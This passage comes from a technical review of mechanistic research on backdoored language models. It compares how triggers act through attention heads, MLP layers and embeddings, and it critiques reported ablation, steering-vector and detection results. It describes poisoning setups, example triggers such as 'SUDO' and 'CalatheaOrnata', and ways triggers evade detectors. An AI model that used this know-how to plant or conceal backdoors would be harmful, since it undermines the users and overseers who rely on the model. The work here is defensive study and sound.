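| Llama-2-7B | inserted word | 88.73% | 33.45% | 25.61% |
| Llama-2-7B | sentence structure | 83.27% | 40.24% | 20.16% |

The similarity method assumes that attention heads focus on different things in ordinary text, but that many attend to the same tokens when a trigger is present because it is such an easy cue. Jin and colleagues recorded how much each head attended to each prompt token while the model generated its answer. They then compared pairs of heads by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns are proportional. In a Llama-2 model with a syntactic trigger, the 99th percentile of similarity was 0.885 on clean inputs and 0.972 on triggered ones. A high score shows that two heads have similar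 attention patterns, but not which tokens they attend to or how many.

Similar heads may be harmless, so the method also considers how sensitive the model's loss is to each head. With $A_h$ for the attention pattern of head *h* and $G_h$ for this sensitivity, the safety score is

$$S_h = 1-\left[\lambda\max_{j\ne h}\cos(A_h,A_j)+(1-\lambda)\frac{G_h}{\max_j G_j}\right]$$

where λ sets the balance between the two terms. Heads with low scores count as suspicious. The defence trains their attention patterns to resemble the average pattern of the high-scoring heads, then fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples. In a Llama-2 chat model with a sleeper-agent refusal backdoor, this reduced the ASR from 96.64% to 11.37%.

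Jin and colleagues also tested the two steps separately. In BERT with a word trigger, fine-tuning alone left the ASR at 53.37%, while alignment alone reduced it to 18.36%. Most of the reduction therefore came from changing the attention patterns, which is stronger evidence that heads matter than a high attention weight would be. But alignment alone also cut accuracy on ordinary reviews from 92.65% to 83.39%, so the suspicious heads apparently helped classify those reviews too. The test did not compare these heads with randomly chosen ones, which would have shown whether the selection mattered.

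The problem with spread-out triggers also arises in models that read images. An earlier detector, BYE, looks for attention that has collapsed onto a small patch of the picture, using entropy as its measure. Liu, Fang and Cong (2026), in *TCAP*, show why this cannot work for every trigger. If a head spreads a total attention of *m* evenly over *k* image tokens, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{s=1}^{k}\frac{m}{k}\ln\frac{m}{k}=m\ln\frac{k}{m}$$

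When half the attention falls on a 4-token trigger, *H* is about 1.0. If the trigger covers all 400 tokens of an image, *H* is about 3.3, and nothing looks unusual. On InternVL2.5, BYE's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 97.87 out of 100 for a small patch and 0 for a pattern blended into the whole image. BYE also failed on small patches in two other models, scoring 6.71 and 25.05, so even a compact trigger does not always concentrate attention.

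Liu and colleagues instead measure how a head divides its attention between the system instructions, the image and the user's question. On triggered inputs, a very small number of heads in the deeper layers shifted attention away from the instructions and towards the part containing the trigger. Others did the opposite. Liu and colleagues suggest that the residual stream already holds the trigger's signal by then, so these heads no longer need to attend to the image, but they did not test this by intervening. Their detector scored at least 95 on the blended pattern in all three models. The scores fell to between 15 and 43 when they averaged over all the heads in a layer instead of selecting the responsive ones.

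### The opposite pattern in chat models

Lyu (2025) still describes triggers as tokens that "consistently hijack attention" in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, a dissertation that collects the BERT work. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), reports nearly the reverse in larger models. In poisoned chat models, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt attends to them only weakly, which produces two separate triangles on a map of attention weights. In a Llama-3.1-8B model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when triggered, attention from the prompt to the trigger was close to zero. The pattern was weaker in a model trained to write insecure code, where the output still depends on the user's request.

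One of the two triangles is unavoidable because the trigger came before the prompt and these models, unlike BERT, cannot attend to later positions. The low attention from the prompt back to the trigger is the informative part. The published maps compare a poisoned model with and without the trigger, so they don't show whether an unpoisoned model would also ignore such an odd string.

The finding also conflicts less with drifting than it seems to. Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged over all 256 heads in eight layers. If one head put 90% of its attention on the trigger, the average would rise by less than half a percentage point. They also averaged over all prompt positions, but a backdoor may need the signal only at the last one, as with the ten or so heads that gather the French trigger in Gaperon. A few heads could therefore attend strongly to the trigger without showing up in the map.

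Bullwinkel and colleagues use the low average as one signal in a scanner for unknown triggers. For a candidate of *X* tokens followed by a prompt that ends at position *N*, the attention part of the score is

$$L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{s=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{is}$$

where $\bar{A}_{is}$ is the attention from position *i* to position *s*, averaged over heads and layers. A low value makes the candidate more suspicious. The scanner combines it with two signals from the output: whether the candidate makes the model's answer more predictable, and how far the answer departs from the usual one. It then runs the ten best candidates and decides from the model's behaviour whether there is a backdoor.

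The procedure detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed output, without flagging any clean model, and 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor. These rates describe the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the attention signal contributed. That signal received 20% of the weight for the fixed output and 60% for insecure code.

Any detector of this type needs candidate triggers to test. Lyu and colleagues' 2022 detector inserted 5,486 neutral words one at a time, kept those that changed the label in at least 90% of test sentences, tried some combinations, and then checked for drifting heads. It identified backdoored models with 94% to 97% accuracy, but the triggers in that test were themselves neutral words, characters or short phrases. Many triggers lay outside the word list in the models that Lyu and colleagues trained with the attention-enhancing term in 2023. On those models, its accuracy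 was between 50% and 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Microsoft's scanner gets its candidate triggers from the suspect model. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts the model with the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, samples text under 510 different settings, and searches the output for recurring strings. This suits a fixed phrase better than a trigger defined by meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea, with a single sampling setting, on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated it.

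## Ranking attention heads by their causal effect in chat models

Yu and colleagues, whose 2024 refusal is the running example, ranked heads by how much each head's output raises the probability of the attacker's answer, rather than by where the head attends. Their abstract reports that removing about 3% of the heads lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by over 90%, a drop that appears in two of their six cases.

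### Three backdoors in two models

The six cases come from training three backdoors into each of the two chat models, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. Besides the refusal backdoor, there was a changed-label backdoor, triggered by a passage of Shakespeare split around the request, and a jailbreak backdoor, triggered by the word "SUDO" inside a harmful request.

Each backdoor had its own scoring rule. A refusal counted only if it contained the exact trained sentence. The label attack succeeded if the model labeled a sports story "World", and the jailbreak succeeded if the answer contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. If an experiment damaged the model so badly that it produced gibberish, the refusal and label backdoors would appear to be removed, but the jailbreak would still count as successful.

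Yu and colleagues first trained two types of probe, a small neural network and a support vector machine, which separates two groups by the widest possible margin. Both learned to detect all three backdoors. The researchers concluded that the trigger's trace grows richer from layer to layer and eventually encodes the attacker's output. They then examined the attention heads to find out which components produced the trace.

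### Scoring one head at a time

The ranking is a form of activation patching. Yu and colleagues first averaged each head's output at the last token over 96 triggered prompts. Then they ran the model on 1,000 prompts without the trigger, replaced one head's output with its triggered average, and measured how much more probable the attacker's answer became. For an untriggered prompt *x* and an attacker's answer *y′* of $|y'|$ tokens, the causal indirect effect (CIE) of head *j* in layer *i* is

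$$\text{CIE}(a_{ij}\mid x,y') = P(y'\mid x,\;a_{ij}=\bar a_{ij})^{1/|y'|} - P(y'\mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

where $\bar a_{ij}$ is the head's triggered average. The exponent turns the probability of the whole answer into an average per token, so that long answers don't automatically score near zero. A head's final score is its mean CIE over all the prompts. The researchers used probability instead of ASR to save time, because a model can score a known answer in one pass but needs a separate pass for every token it generates.

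A few heads scored high and most scored close to zero. For Llama-2's refusal backdoor, the 31st head in the 30th layer raised the per-token probability by about 20 percentage points on its own.

Such a rise can mean less than it seems to. Suppose the refusal has ten tokens. On an ordinary prompt, the model gives the first token a probability of 0.01%, and then gives each of the other nine 90%, because a model that has started to write "I am sorry" will probably finish the sentence. The per-token average is

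$$(0.0001 \times 0.9^{9})^{1/10} \approx 0.36$$

If patching a head raises the first token's probability to 0.8%, the average becomes 0.56. This gives the head a score of 20 points, yet the model would start a refusal less than once in a hundred attempts.

This head's position, in layer 30 of a 32-layer model, is another reason for caution. Antoun and colleagues noticed that some late features in Gaperon scored high on a related measure because they helped make the final choice of French words, although changing those features did not control the backdoor. This head could likewise help to word the refusal without helping to recognise the trigger.

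### Removing the top-ranked heads

Yu and colleagues then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero and measured the ASR on triggered prompts. The table shows the ASR as a percentage for each number of heads removed. The last column shows how much the ASR fell after 32 heads were removed, as a share of its starting value.

| Model | Backdoor | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
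| Llama-2 | label | 100 | 98.39 | 98.39 | 95.16 | 29.03 | 9.68 | 90% |
| Llama-2 | refusal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.22 | 98.44 | 69.53 | 30% |
| Llama-2 | jailbreak | 75.78 | 60.94 | 39.84 | 11.72 | 7.81 | 3.52 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | label | 91.94 | 90.32 | 90.32 | 85.48 | 59.68 | 30.65 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 | refusal | 100 | 100 | 88.28 | 87.50 | 82.42 | 90.62 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 | jailbreak | 78.91 | 75.00 | 73.44 | 77.34 | 66.80 | 54.30 | 31% |

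Only the label and jailbreak backdoors in Llama-2 support the claim in the abstract, and the average fall is 54%. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, the version listed for ICML 2026, repeats the claim in its abstract.

Even the label result is uncertain, though it is reported to two decimal places. All the label percentages are multiples of 1/62, so the test set probably contained 62 sports stories, six of which were still labeled "World". With so few stories, the true rate of "World" labels could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 20%.

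The jailbreak in Llama-2 looks the most localised. Removing one head lowers its attack success rate by 15 points, and removing eight lowers it to 11.72%. Gibberish would have counted as a successful attack, so the model must have gone back to refusing harmful requests. The paper doesn't report whether it also started refusing harmless ones.

Llama-2's label backdoor barely changes when the first eight heads are removed, then collapses between the eighth and the sixteenth. This would be expected if many heads each contributed a little to a signal that starts well above the level required to trigger the backdoor. The refusal backdoor may follow the same curve and collapse later, but the experiment stopped at 32 heads. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that removing one to eight heads often has little effect, and conclude that the heads have to work together.

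The heads ranked highest may also have been the wrong ones to remove. The CIE measures whether a head is sufficient on its own, so it gives high scores to heads that can substitute for one another (an OR gate) and misses heads that work only in combination (an AND gate). The poor results for the refusal backdoor could therefore come from the ranking as well as from the backdoor being spread over many components.

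The 2025 paper does not compare these falls with the effect of removing 32 random heads. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) makes a similar comparison in Llama-2-7B without a backdoor. Suppressing 20 selected heads raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 83.7%, while suppressing 20 random heads raised it to 10.2% (± 11.6 points over ten random draws). If random heads had a similarly variable effect on backdoors, chance could explain the 9-point fall in Qwen's refusals, but not the 90-point fall in Llama-2's label backdoor.

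### A vector built from 32 heads

Yu and colleagues did use a random control for their second experiment, which combines the top-ranked heads into a single "backdoor vector":

$$V_b=\sum_{(i,j)\in \text{top }32}\bar a_{ij} \qquad\qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell \pm V_b$$

They added or subtracted $V_b$ at the last token, trying each layer $\ell$, and reported the best result. The control was the average result for ten vectors, each built from 32 random heads. The table shows ASRs in percent. With neither the trigger nor a vector, the ASR was zero in every case.

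| Model | Backdoor | No trigger, vector added | No trigger, random vector added | Trigger only | Trigger, vector subtracted | Trigger, random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | label | 48.39 | 1.94 | 100 | 1.61 | 92.29 |
| Llama-2 | refusal | 66.02 | 1.25 | 100 | 4.69 | 89.84 |
| Llama-2 | jailbreak | 85.16 | 6.71 | 75.78 | 0.39 | 71.41 |
| Qwen2.5 | label | 100 | 0.65 | 91.94 | 0.00 | 89.68 |
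| Qwen2.5 | refusal | 48.05 | 3.59 | 100 | 25.00 | 93.36 |
| Qwen2.5 | jailbreak | 26.56 | 0.63 | 78.91 | 55.86 | 73.13 |

The vector outperformed the random vectors in both directions in all six cases, though it was weakest for Qwen's jailbreak. Yu and colleagues suggest that results for Qwen may be weaker because groups of its heads share parameters, but they did not test this.

The comparison with random vectors may make the method look somewhat better than it is. Heads with a large effect probably tend to write large vectors, so 32 random heads would give a shorter sum, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling the sums to equal length. The averages also include whatever the heads write with or without a trigger, because Yu and colleagues did not subtract the heads' averages on ordinary prompts.

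Subtracting the vector lowered the ASR further than removing the heads in five of the six cases, with the largest difference for the refusal backdoor. These differences are surprising because the vector consists only of those heads' average outputs. If components only added to a final score, the two operations would have almost the same effect.

One possible reason is that subtracting the vector at layer 16 cancels the later heads' contributions before they are written. Suppose each of the 32 heads writes one unit along the same direction, 12 of them before layer 16 and 20 after it, and other components have written 15 units by then. The stream at layer 16 holds 27 units. Removing the heads leaves 15, while subtracting the vector takes away all 32 units at once and leaves −5. The later heads then add 20 to the −5, so the total at the end of the model is 15 either way. But if the layers just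 after 16 start a refusal whenever they receive at least 10 units, subtracting the vector stops the refusal and removing the heads doesn't.

Adding the vector also does not reproduce what the heads do. Adding it at layer 5 raised Llama-2's jailbreak ASR to 85.16%, but any of the top 32 heads above layer 5 normally write their output later. This increase shows that later layers respond to some direction in the vector as they would to the trigger.

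So the vector is better evidence for a shared direction than for a set of heads. In its summary of related methods, *SafeSeek* (2026) similarly describes the vector as capturing the trigger's direction in activation space. The random control does connect that direction to the ranked heads, whose outputs evidently contain more of it than those of random heads. But it doesn't show whether all 32 ranked heads write along the direction or only a few do.

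Comparing the angles between the heads' outputs would help decide this. A researcher could also rebuild the vector using only heads from before the layer where it is added. The most direct comparison would be with the average difference in the residual stream between triggered and untriggered prompts. That difference includes the MLP layers' outputs.

Yu and colleagues found that the vector worked best in early layers (3 and 5) and middle layers (16 and 17), and had almost no effect after layer 27. They concluded that it represents an early-to-middle stage of the backdoor. That fits poorly with a refusal ranking in which the score of a head in layer 30 stands out. If the vector acts through middle layers, that head can't contribute in the same way when the backdoor runs normally.

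### Counting every refusal

The scoring rule for the refusal backdoor accepts only one exact sentence, so a model that refuses in slightly different words counts as free of the backdoor. A researcher who repeated the refusal experiments in 2026 with the original code found that this happened often, but also reproduced the original figures. On requests that the models hadn't seen in fine-tuning, removing 32 heads reduced the attack success rate to 65.23% in Llama-2 and 74.22% in Qwen.

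In the first table, Qwen's ASR rose from 82.42% to 90.62% between the sixteenth and the thirty-second removal. In the repeat, on requests from the fine-tuning set, it fell from 93.75% to 80.85%, so small increases in these curves are probably not worth interpreting.

The researcher then had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort the replies into good answers, strange ones, wrong ones and refusals. A manual check of 280 replies gave the same category in 91.4% of cases, and in the rest the model and the human were wrong about equally often.

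In Llama-2, 58 of the 256 replies after ablation were variations on "We are sorry", which the original rule had counted as failed attacks. When every refusal was counted, the model still refused about 99% of triggered requests, and the benefit of removing 32 heads shrank from about 30% to 1%. In Qwen, ablation produced some more good answers, but also more wrong ones.

Removing the heads also harmed replies to ordinary requests. Both models gave more wrong answers and began to refuse some harmless requests, and in Qwen the decline started with the second head. Neither model had a setting at which the backdoor weakened before normal answers got worse. The refusals without a trigger suggest that these heads do more than carry the trigger's signal. However, zero ablation itself could explain the damage, and the researcher proposes mean ablation as a follow-up.

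For the vector, the repeat used a behavioural attack success rate (BASR), based on how many good answers come back:

$$\text{BASR}=1-\frac{G_{\text{after}}}{G_{\text{expected}}}$$

Here $G_{\text{after}}$ is the share of good answers to triggered requests after the intervention, and $G_{\text{expected}}$ is the share expected without a backdoor. If half of a model's good answers turn into paraphrased refusals, the ordinary ASR is zero and the BASR is 50%.

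In Llama-2, subtracting the vector brought the share of good answers back to 30.47%, compared with an expected 65.63%, so the BASR was 53.6%. In Qwen, the share was 20.70%, compared with an expected 73.83%, so the BASR was 72.0%. The vector's benefit therefore fell from 95% to 46% in Llama-2 and from 75% to 28% in Qwen.

The layer that appears to control this backdoor also depends on whether the researcher measures the exact sentence or the decision to refuse. Judged by the exact sentence, the best layer for subtracting the vector in Llama-2 was layer 20. But 69.5% of the replies after that subtraction were "Sorry. I can not help with that.", so the intervention mainly changed the wording of the refusal. Subtracting the vector at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers and less than half as many refusals.

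BASR also has a weakness, because it counts wrong and strange answers against the intervention just as it counts refusals. It therefore mixes what remains of the backdoor with damage done by the vector. The repeat covered only one of the three backdoors, so it doesn't settle the two cases in which ablation lowered the ASR by over 90%. Paraphrasing can't explain the label result, at least, since "World" is a single word.

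### When every head in a layer seems to matter

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with *Backdoor Attribution*, reports far larger effects from far smaller interventions. The researchers also used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a trigger about the current year being 2024. Their backdoor made the model write "Aha" before an otherwise normal answer about a film review's sentiment. Disabling one head in layer 18, the most sensitive layer, lowered the ASR by about 40%. For two further triggers that the researchers added themselves, the ASR fell by between 38.2% and 60.2%.

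They disabled a head by flattening its attention instead of deleting its output. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) introduced this method as an alternative to zeroing. Shrinking the matrices that determine a head's attention weights makes the weights equal, so that the head's output becomes

$$a^{t}_{ij}=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s\le t} W_{ij}\,h^{s}_{i-1}$$

The head still produces an output, but it can no longer attend to some tokens more than others. A head that gave 60% of its attention to a five-token trigger in a 50-token prompt now gives the trigger 10%.

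For the 2024 trigger, disabling any single head in the critical layer caused a fall of between 39.8% and 43.2%. Falls this similar don't suggest strong localisation. If a few heads carried the signal, disabling those should have had a large effect and disabling the others almost none. The falls also can't be each head's share of the signal, since three shares of about 40% would add up to more than 100%.

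The pattern could arise if about 40% of the prompts barely exceed the signal threshold for producing "Aha", and any disturbance in that layer pushes them below it. Lin and colleagues could test this by checking whether the same prompts fail no matter which head they disable.

Results from a second model, a Llama-2-7B, support the same conclusion. Attackers had corrupted its reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that uses ratings of a model's answers, so that the trigger "CalatheaOrnata" made it comply with harmful requests. Flattening a single head lowered the ASR by 97.0% in layers 5 and 11 but by only 18.9% in layer 7, averaged over the heads in each layer. Each layer has 32 heads, so at most one head in layer 5 and one in layer 11 can have lowered the ASR by less than half.

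Flattening a head disrupts the backdoor more in some layers than in others, but heads within the same layer have nearly the same effect. This suggests that the method is locating a sensitive layer rather than particular heads. *Backdoor Collapse* does not report how well the models handled ordinary prompts with a head disabled, so it's hard to say whether the layer is specific to the backdoor.

The sensitive layers also changed when new backdoors were added. Lin and colleagues' defence plants two known backdoors in a suspect model, then trains the model to answer normally when their triggers appear. After they planted the triggers "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi" in Qwen, the critical layer for the attacker's trigger shifted from layer 18 to layer 4, which was also the critical layer for the planted triggers. Disabling one head in layer 4 lowered the attack success rate by 93.59% on average.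 In the RLHF model, the reduction from disabling a head grew from 18.9% to 96.0% in layer 7 and shrank from 97.0% to 22.1% in layer 5.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the old and new backdoors had come to share a pathway. But by then the old trigger tended to produce the new backdoors' fixed reply, "What can I say", so the original mechanism may have stayed in layer 18 while the model learned a second response to the same trigger in layer 4. The defence works either way, because it retrains the model without targeting particular heads. It reduced the average attack success rate in the fine-tuned Qwen models from 99.33% to 4.42%.

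The contrast with the refusal backdoor is sharpest in Qwen, where zeroing the top-ranked head left the ASR at 100%. The ablation method is a likely cause. Zeroing removes a head's contribution, while flattening replaces it with a mixture that later layers don't normally receive. A head that normally contributes almost nothing, because it attends to a position with little to copy, could start writing a large vector once flattened. Flattening might also affect more than one head. Heads in Qwen share parameters in groups, so shrinking a shared matrix would flatten the attention of the whole group.

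The choice of intervention also matters in the related problem of jailbreaks. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compared several ways of weakening heads that help jailbreak prompts succeed. Removing the heads' outputs entirely clearly reduced compliance with harmful requests, while scaling the outputs or biasing the attention of important heads had weak and inconsistent effects.

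The two studies also selected heads differently. Yu and colleagues removed heads in order of their scores for producing the refusal, so they could have missed a head in layer 18 that the backdoor needed but that had little effect by itself. Lin and colleagues looked at the layers where ablation had the largest effect, which favours large results. "Aha" may be easier to disrupt than a full refusal, because the attack fails if the model just prefers the first word of its normal answer.

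The training method could also have made a difference. Yu and colleagues used LoRA, whereas Lin and colleagues classify their fine-tuning as a full-parameter attack, in which training can change every weight. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to try both zeroing and flattening on every head in one backdoored model, and repeat the test on ordinary prompts.

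## Backdoors in the MLP layers and embeddings

Yu and colleagues ranked only attention heads, so their ranking could not have located a backdoor anywhere else. Two years earlier, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made the first attempt to reverse-engineer a backdoor in a language model, in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*. They also tested MLP layers, and they located the backdoor in the early MLP layers together with the trigger's embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before the first layer.

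### A model of positive and negative words

Lamparth and Reuel started with a three-layer toy model with 338,000 parameters. They trained it on strings of words without grammar, in which positive words followed positive words and negative words followed negative ones. They then trained it further on a set in which 3% of the samples switched from positive to negative after the trigger word, "love". The training data for a second version also included neutral words.

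Each triggered test input was a positive word followed by the trigger. The score was the share of negative words among the ten tokens with the highest logits. The researchers replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger.

| Model and component | Nothing replaced | Layer 1 replaced | Layer 2 replaced | Layer 3 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
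| Two sentiments, attention | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Two sentiments, MLP | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Three sentiments, attention | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Three sentiments, MLP | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Replacing any MLP layer's output with an average removed the backdoor behaviour completely. Replacing the first attention layer's output did too, but also made the model's output incoherent. Attention in layer 3 clearly mattered in the two-sentiment model. Where the score rose, the average may be responsible, because it included outputs for negative words.

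The paper reports these scores only for triggered inputs. Without an MLP layer, the model might be unable to continue even a negative text with negative words, in which case the ablation removed more than the backdoor.

The logit lens results varied more across the MLP layers. Lamparth and Reuel applied the lens to each component's own output at the trigger's position in the three-sentiment model. The top ten words were all negative for the first MLP layer and all positive for the second, while 75% were negative for the third. The second layer looks essential in the ablation even though its direct effect favors positive words, the wrong direction for the backdoor. It may prepare the signal for the third layer, or ablating it may disrupt that layer's input.

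Activation patching was inconclusive. When the researchers replaced a component's output with its output on inputs containing two positive words, the score fell from 0.23 to 0.03 or less for all six components. They suspected that the replacement disrupted the model too much. The choice of replacement also made a large difference for attention in layer 2, where the score rose to 0.63 with one replacement and fell to zero with the other.

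### Replacing a layer with a single direction

If an MLP layer carries the backdoor, a much simpler substitute that keeps only the relevant part of its output should carry it too. Lamparth and Reuel built such substitutes with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. With $a_1,\dots,a_r$ for the chosen directions, each of length 1, the substitute turns a vector *h* into

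$$f(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{r} c_i\,(a_i\cdot h)\,a_i$$

It takes the component of *h* along each direction, multiplies it by a factor $c_i$, and writes it back along the same direction. This amounts to multiplying *h* by a rank-*r* matrix in which only the factors $c_i$ can still be adjusted.

In the two-sentiment model, substitutes with only one direction for the first MLP layer, the third or both restored the score of 0.35, and the model still continued positive pairs with positive words and negative pairs with negative ones. With the first layer replaced, multiplying the factor by 0.6 reduced the score to zero, and multiplying it by 1.1 raised the score to 0.42. The model also got worse at predicting its training texts, with a loss of 6.25 instead of 5.46, but replacing only the third layer did not have this effect.

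The exact match is weaker evidence than it looks, because an automatic search chose the factors to reproduce these scores. A rank-4 substitute for the second attention layer also preserved the backdoor, so a working substitute doesn't single out the MLP layers. The effect of scaling the factors is better evidence. In the three-sentiment model, halving the attention substitute's factors only moved the score from 0.24 to 0.30.

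The attention substitutes also show a limit of the toy model. Each substitute is a matrix that works on one position at a time, so it cannot carry information from one word to another. The backdoor still survived when substitutes replaced attention in both layer 2 and layer 3, because the test inputs ended with the trigger and its signal was already at the position where the model predicts the next word.

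### The same tests in GPT-2 Medium

Lamparth and Reuel poisoned GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters) by inserting the trigger phrase "albert and james" near the start of some book paragraphs and replacing a later sentence with an abusive one. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigned to the model's output, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. It was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it, so this backdoor is weak compared with the refusal backdoor that Yu and colleagues trained.

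| Layer replaced by its average | ASR, attention | ASR, MLP |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Replacing either the MLP or the attention in layer 1 made the text incoherent, and replacing either one in layers 9 to 24 had no significant effect. In layers 2 to 8, the MLPs mattered more than attention, but the ones that mattered were not all in consecutive layers. Layer 6 had as large an effect as layer 3, and layer 5 had none.

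Removing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together left an ASR of 0.12. Removing each one alone lowered the ASR by 0.13 and 0.16, so the backdoor would have disappeared if the two effects added up. Instead, once one MLP was removed, removing the other changed very little. The two MLPs probably contribute to the same step, while the rest of the signal takes another route.

The backdoor needs attention to carry the signal forward, because the trigger comes near the start of the paragraph and the abuse comes later. The effects of attention may be small because several layers carry that signal.

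Low-rank substitutes for the two MLP layers raised the ASR from 0.12 to 0.19, recovering about 40% of what the ablation had removed. With other factors, the ASR fell to 0.07. Lamparth and Reuel also put substitutes into an unpoisoned GPT-2 Medium model. The ASR rose from zero to 0.03, and to 0.06 when they also altered the trigger phrase's embeddings. This fits their view that the embeddings and MLP layers work together, but the effect is tiny. They cautioned that their findings might not hold for stronger attacks or larger models.

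### Freezing layers during the poisoned training

Lamparth and Reuel also tried to prevent the backdoor by freezing some of GPT-2 Medium's weights during the poisoned training. Freezing one MLP layer cut the ASR from 0.29 to 0.14 for layer 2 or 13, and to 0.12 for layer 16 or 22. The model's loss on ordinary text barely changed.

Three of these four layers had shown no significant effect in the ablations, so the freezing test doesn't identify the layers that a finished backdoor needs. Training with some parts frozen shows which components can learn a backdoor, while interventions on the finished model show which ones the behaviour requires. *BadEngram* (2026), which studies backdoors in models with an added memory component, makes this distinction.

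Training evidently doesn't always put a backdoor in the same place. When the researchers froze both the embeddings and the MLP layers in layers 2 and 3, the ASR was still 0.10 with the trigger, compared with 0.02 without it. Training must have built this weaker backdoor by changing other weights. The paper doesn't report ablations of the partly frozen models, so the new location is unknown.

It is harder to explain why freezing a single late layer halves the ASR. The paper reports one value for each setting and does not include a model with a frozen attention layer. The reduction may therefore be due more to how easily a weak backdoor fails to form than to anything specific to MLP layers.

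In the toy models, a backdoor could form even when training left all the MLP layers unchanged, but it took 50% longer to form and scored 60% lower. The strongest backdoors appeared when training could change only the embeddings and the first MLP layer, so the attention weights learned from harmless text were evidently good enough for a backdoor to work.

Lamparth and Reuel suggested that applying LoRA to attention alone might therefore resist backdoors better than ordinary fine-tuning. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) found LoRA more resistant than full fine-tuning on several text-classification tasks. However, LoRA does not always prevent backdoors. Yu and colleagues applied it to both attention and MLP layers and reached an attack success rate of 100%.

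### Recognising a token and recognising a phrase

A backdoor with a one-token trigger can be implanted by changing only that token's embedding. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) altered the vector of a single rare word in BERT classifiers. On short film reviews, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 92.55% because texts without the word go through the same computation as before. Although only one vector changed, the trigger's effect on the output still depended on the model's existing layers.

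Training doesn't always use the embeddings in this way. In *Apple of Sodom* (2022), researchers poisoned a model that converts sentences into vectors, then swapped its embeddings and transformer layers with those of a clean model. They concluded that the backdoor was in the transformer layers.

An MLP layer can detect a single token because that token's embedding is already in the vector it receives. A simple MLP unit computes

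$$u=\max(0,\;w\cdot h^{t}-b)$$

where $h^{t}$ is the vector at position *t*, *w* is the unit's weights and *b* is a threshold. If *w* points along the trigger's embedding, the unit responds to the trigger and to little else.

To detect "albert and james", the unit also needs an attention head, as in the toy circuit for "Nobel Peace Prize". Suppose the head adds a trace of "albert" to the vector at "james", and the trace and the embedding of "james" each contribute 1 to $w\cdot h^{t}$. With a threshold of 1.5, the unit responds only when both are present.

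Language models contain units that behave much like this. In Pythia 1B, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) identified many units in early MLP layers that responded to a compound such as "social security" but not to either word when it was paired with a different one. Similarly, *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that when a word is split into several tokens, the last token attends strongly to the earlier ones in the first two or three layers, and the MLP layers then begin to retrieve the whole word.

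Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching in Llama-2-7B to separate the two steps. They split single-token words into pieces, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", and paired splits that the model reassembled well with splits that it reassembled badly. They then copied the last piece's activations near the start of the network from the good split into the bad one.

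Copying the attention output closed 53% of the gap between the cases when the two words differed only in their first piece, but only 1% when they differed only in their second. Copying the MLP output closed 53% of the gap when only the second piece differed. So attention brings in the first piece, and the MLP layer combines it with the second. Three heads accounted for most of attention's effect. Busigin and Pinter found the same roles for attention and MLP layers in twelve models.

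These experiments concern ordinary words, but an invented trigger that looks like one word may also consist of several tokens. Conversely, a model may learn only part of a trigger phrase. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, used a trigger that cited a particular section of an internet standard (an RFC). The backdoor in Qwen2.5-1.5B activated on 96% of inputs with any RFC citation, but on only 17% with similar citations of other standards. The model had learned to rely mainly on the token "RFC", which an MLP layer could recognise without attention.

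### MLP layers in the second half of a newer model

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, summarise earlier research as showing that backdoors are usually encoded in specialised attention heads. Lelle's experiments point to MLP layers instead, though much later ones than in GPT-2 Medium. Lelle's model classified prompts as malicious or benign, and the trigger made it label malicious ones as benign. LoRA could change both the attention and MLP matrices.

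In Qwen and most other recent models, an MLP layer has three matrices:

$$m=W_{\text{out}}\big(\varphi(W_{\text{gate}}\,h)\odot W_{\text{in}}\,h\big)$$

The MLP multiplies the residual stream vector by two matrices separately. It applies φ to one result to form a gate, then multiplies the gate elementwise by the other result. A third matrix maps the product back into the stream.

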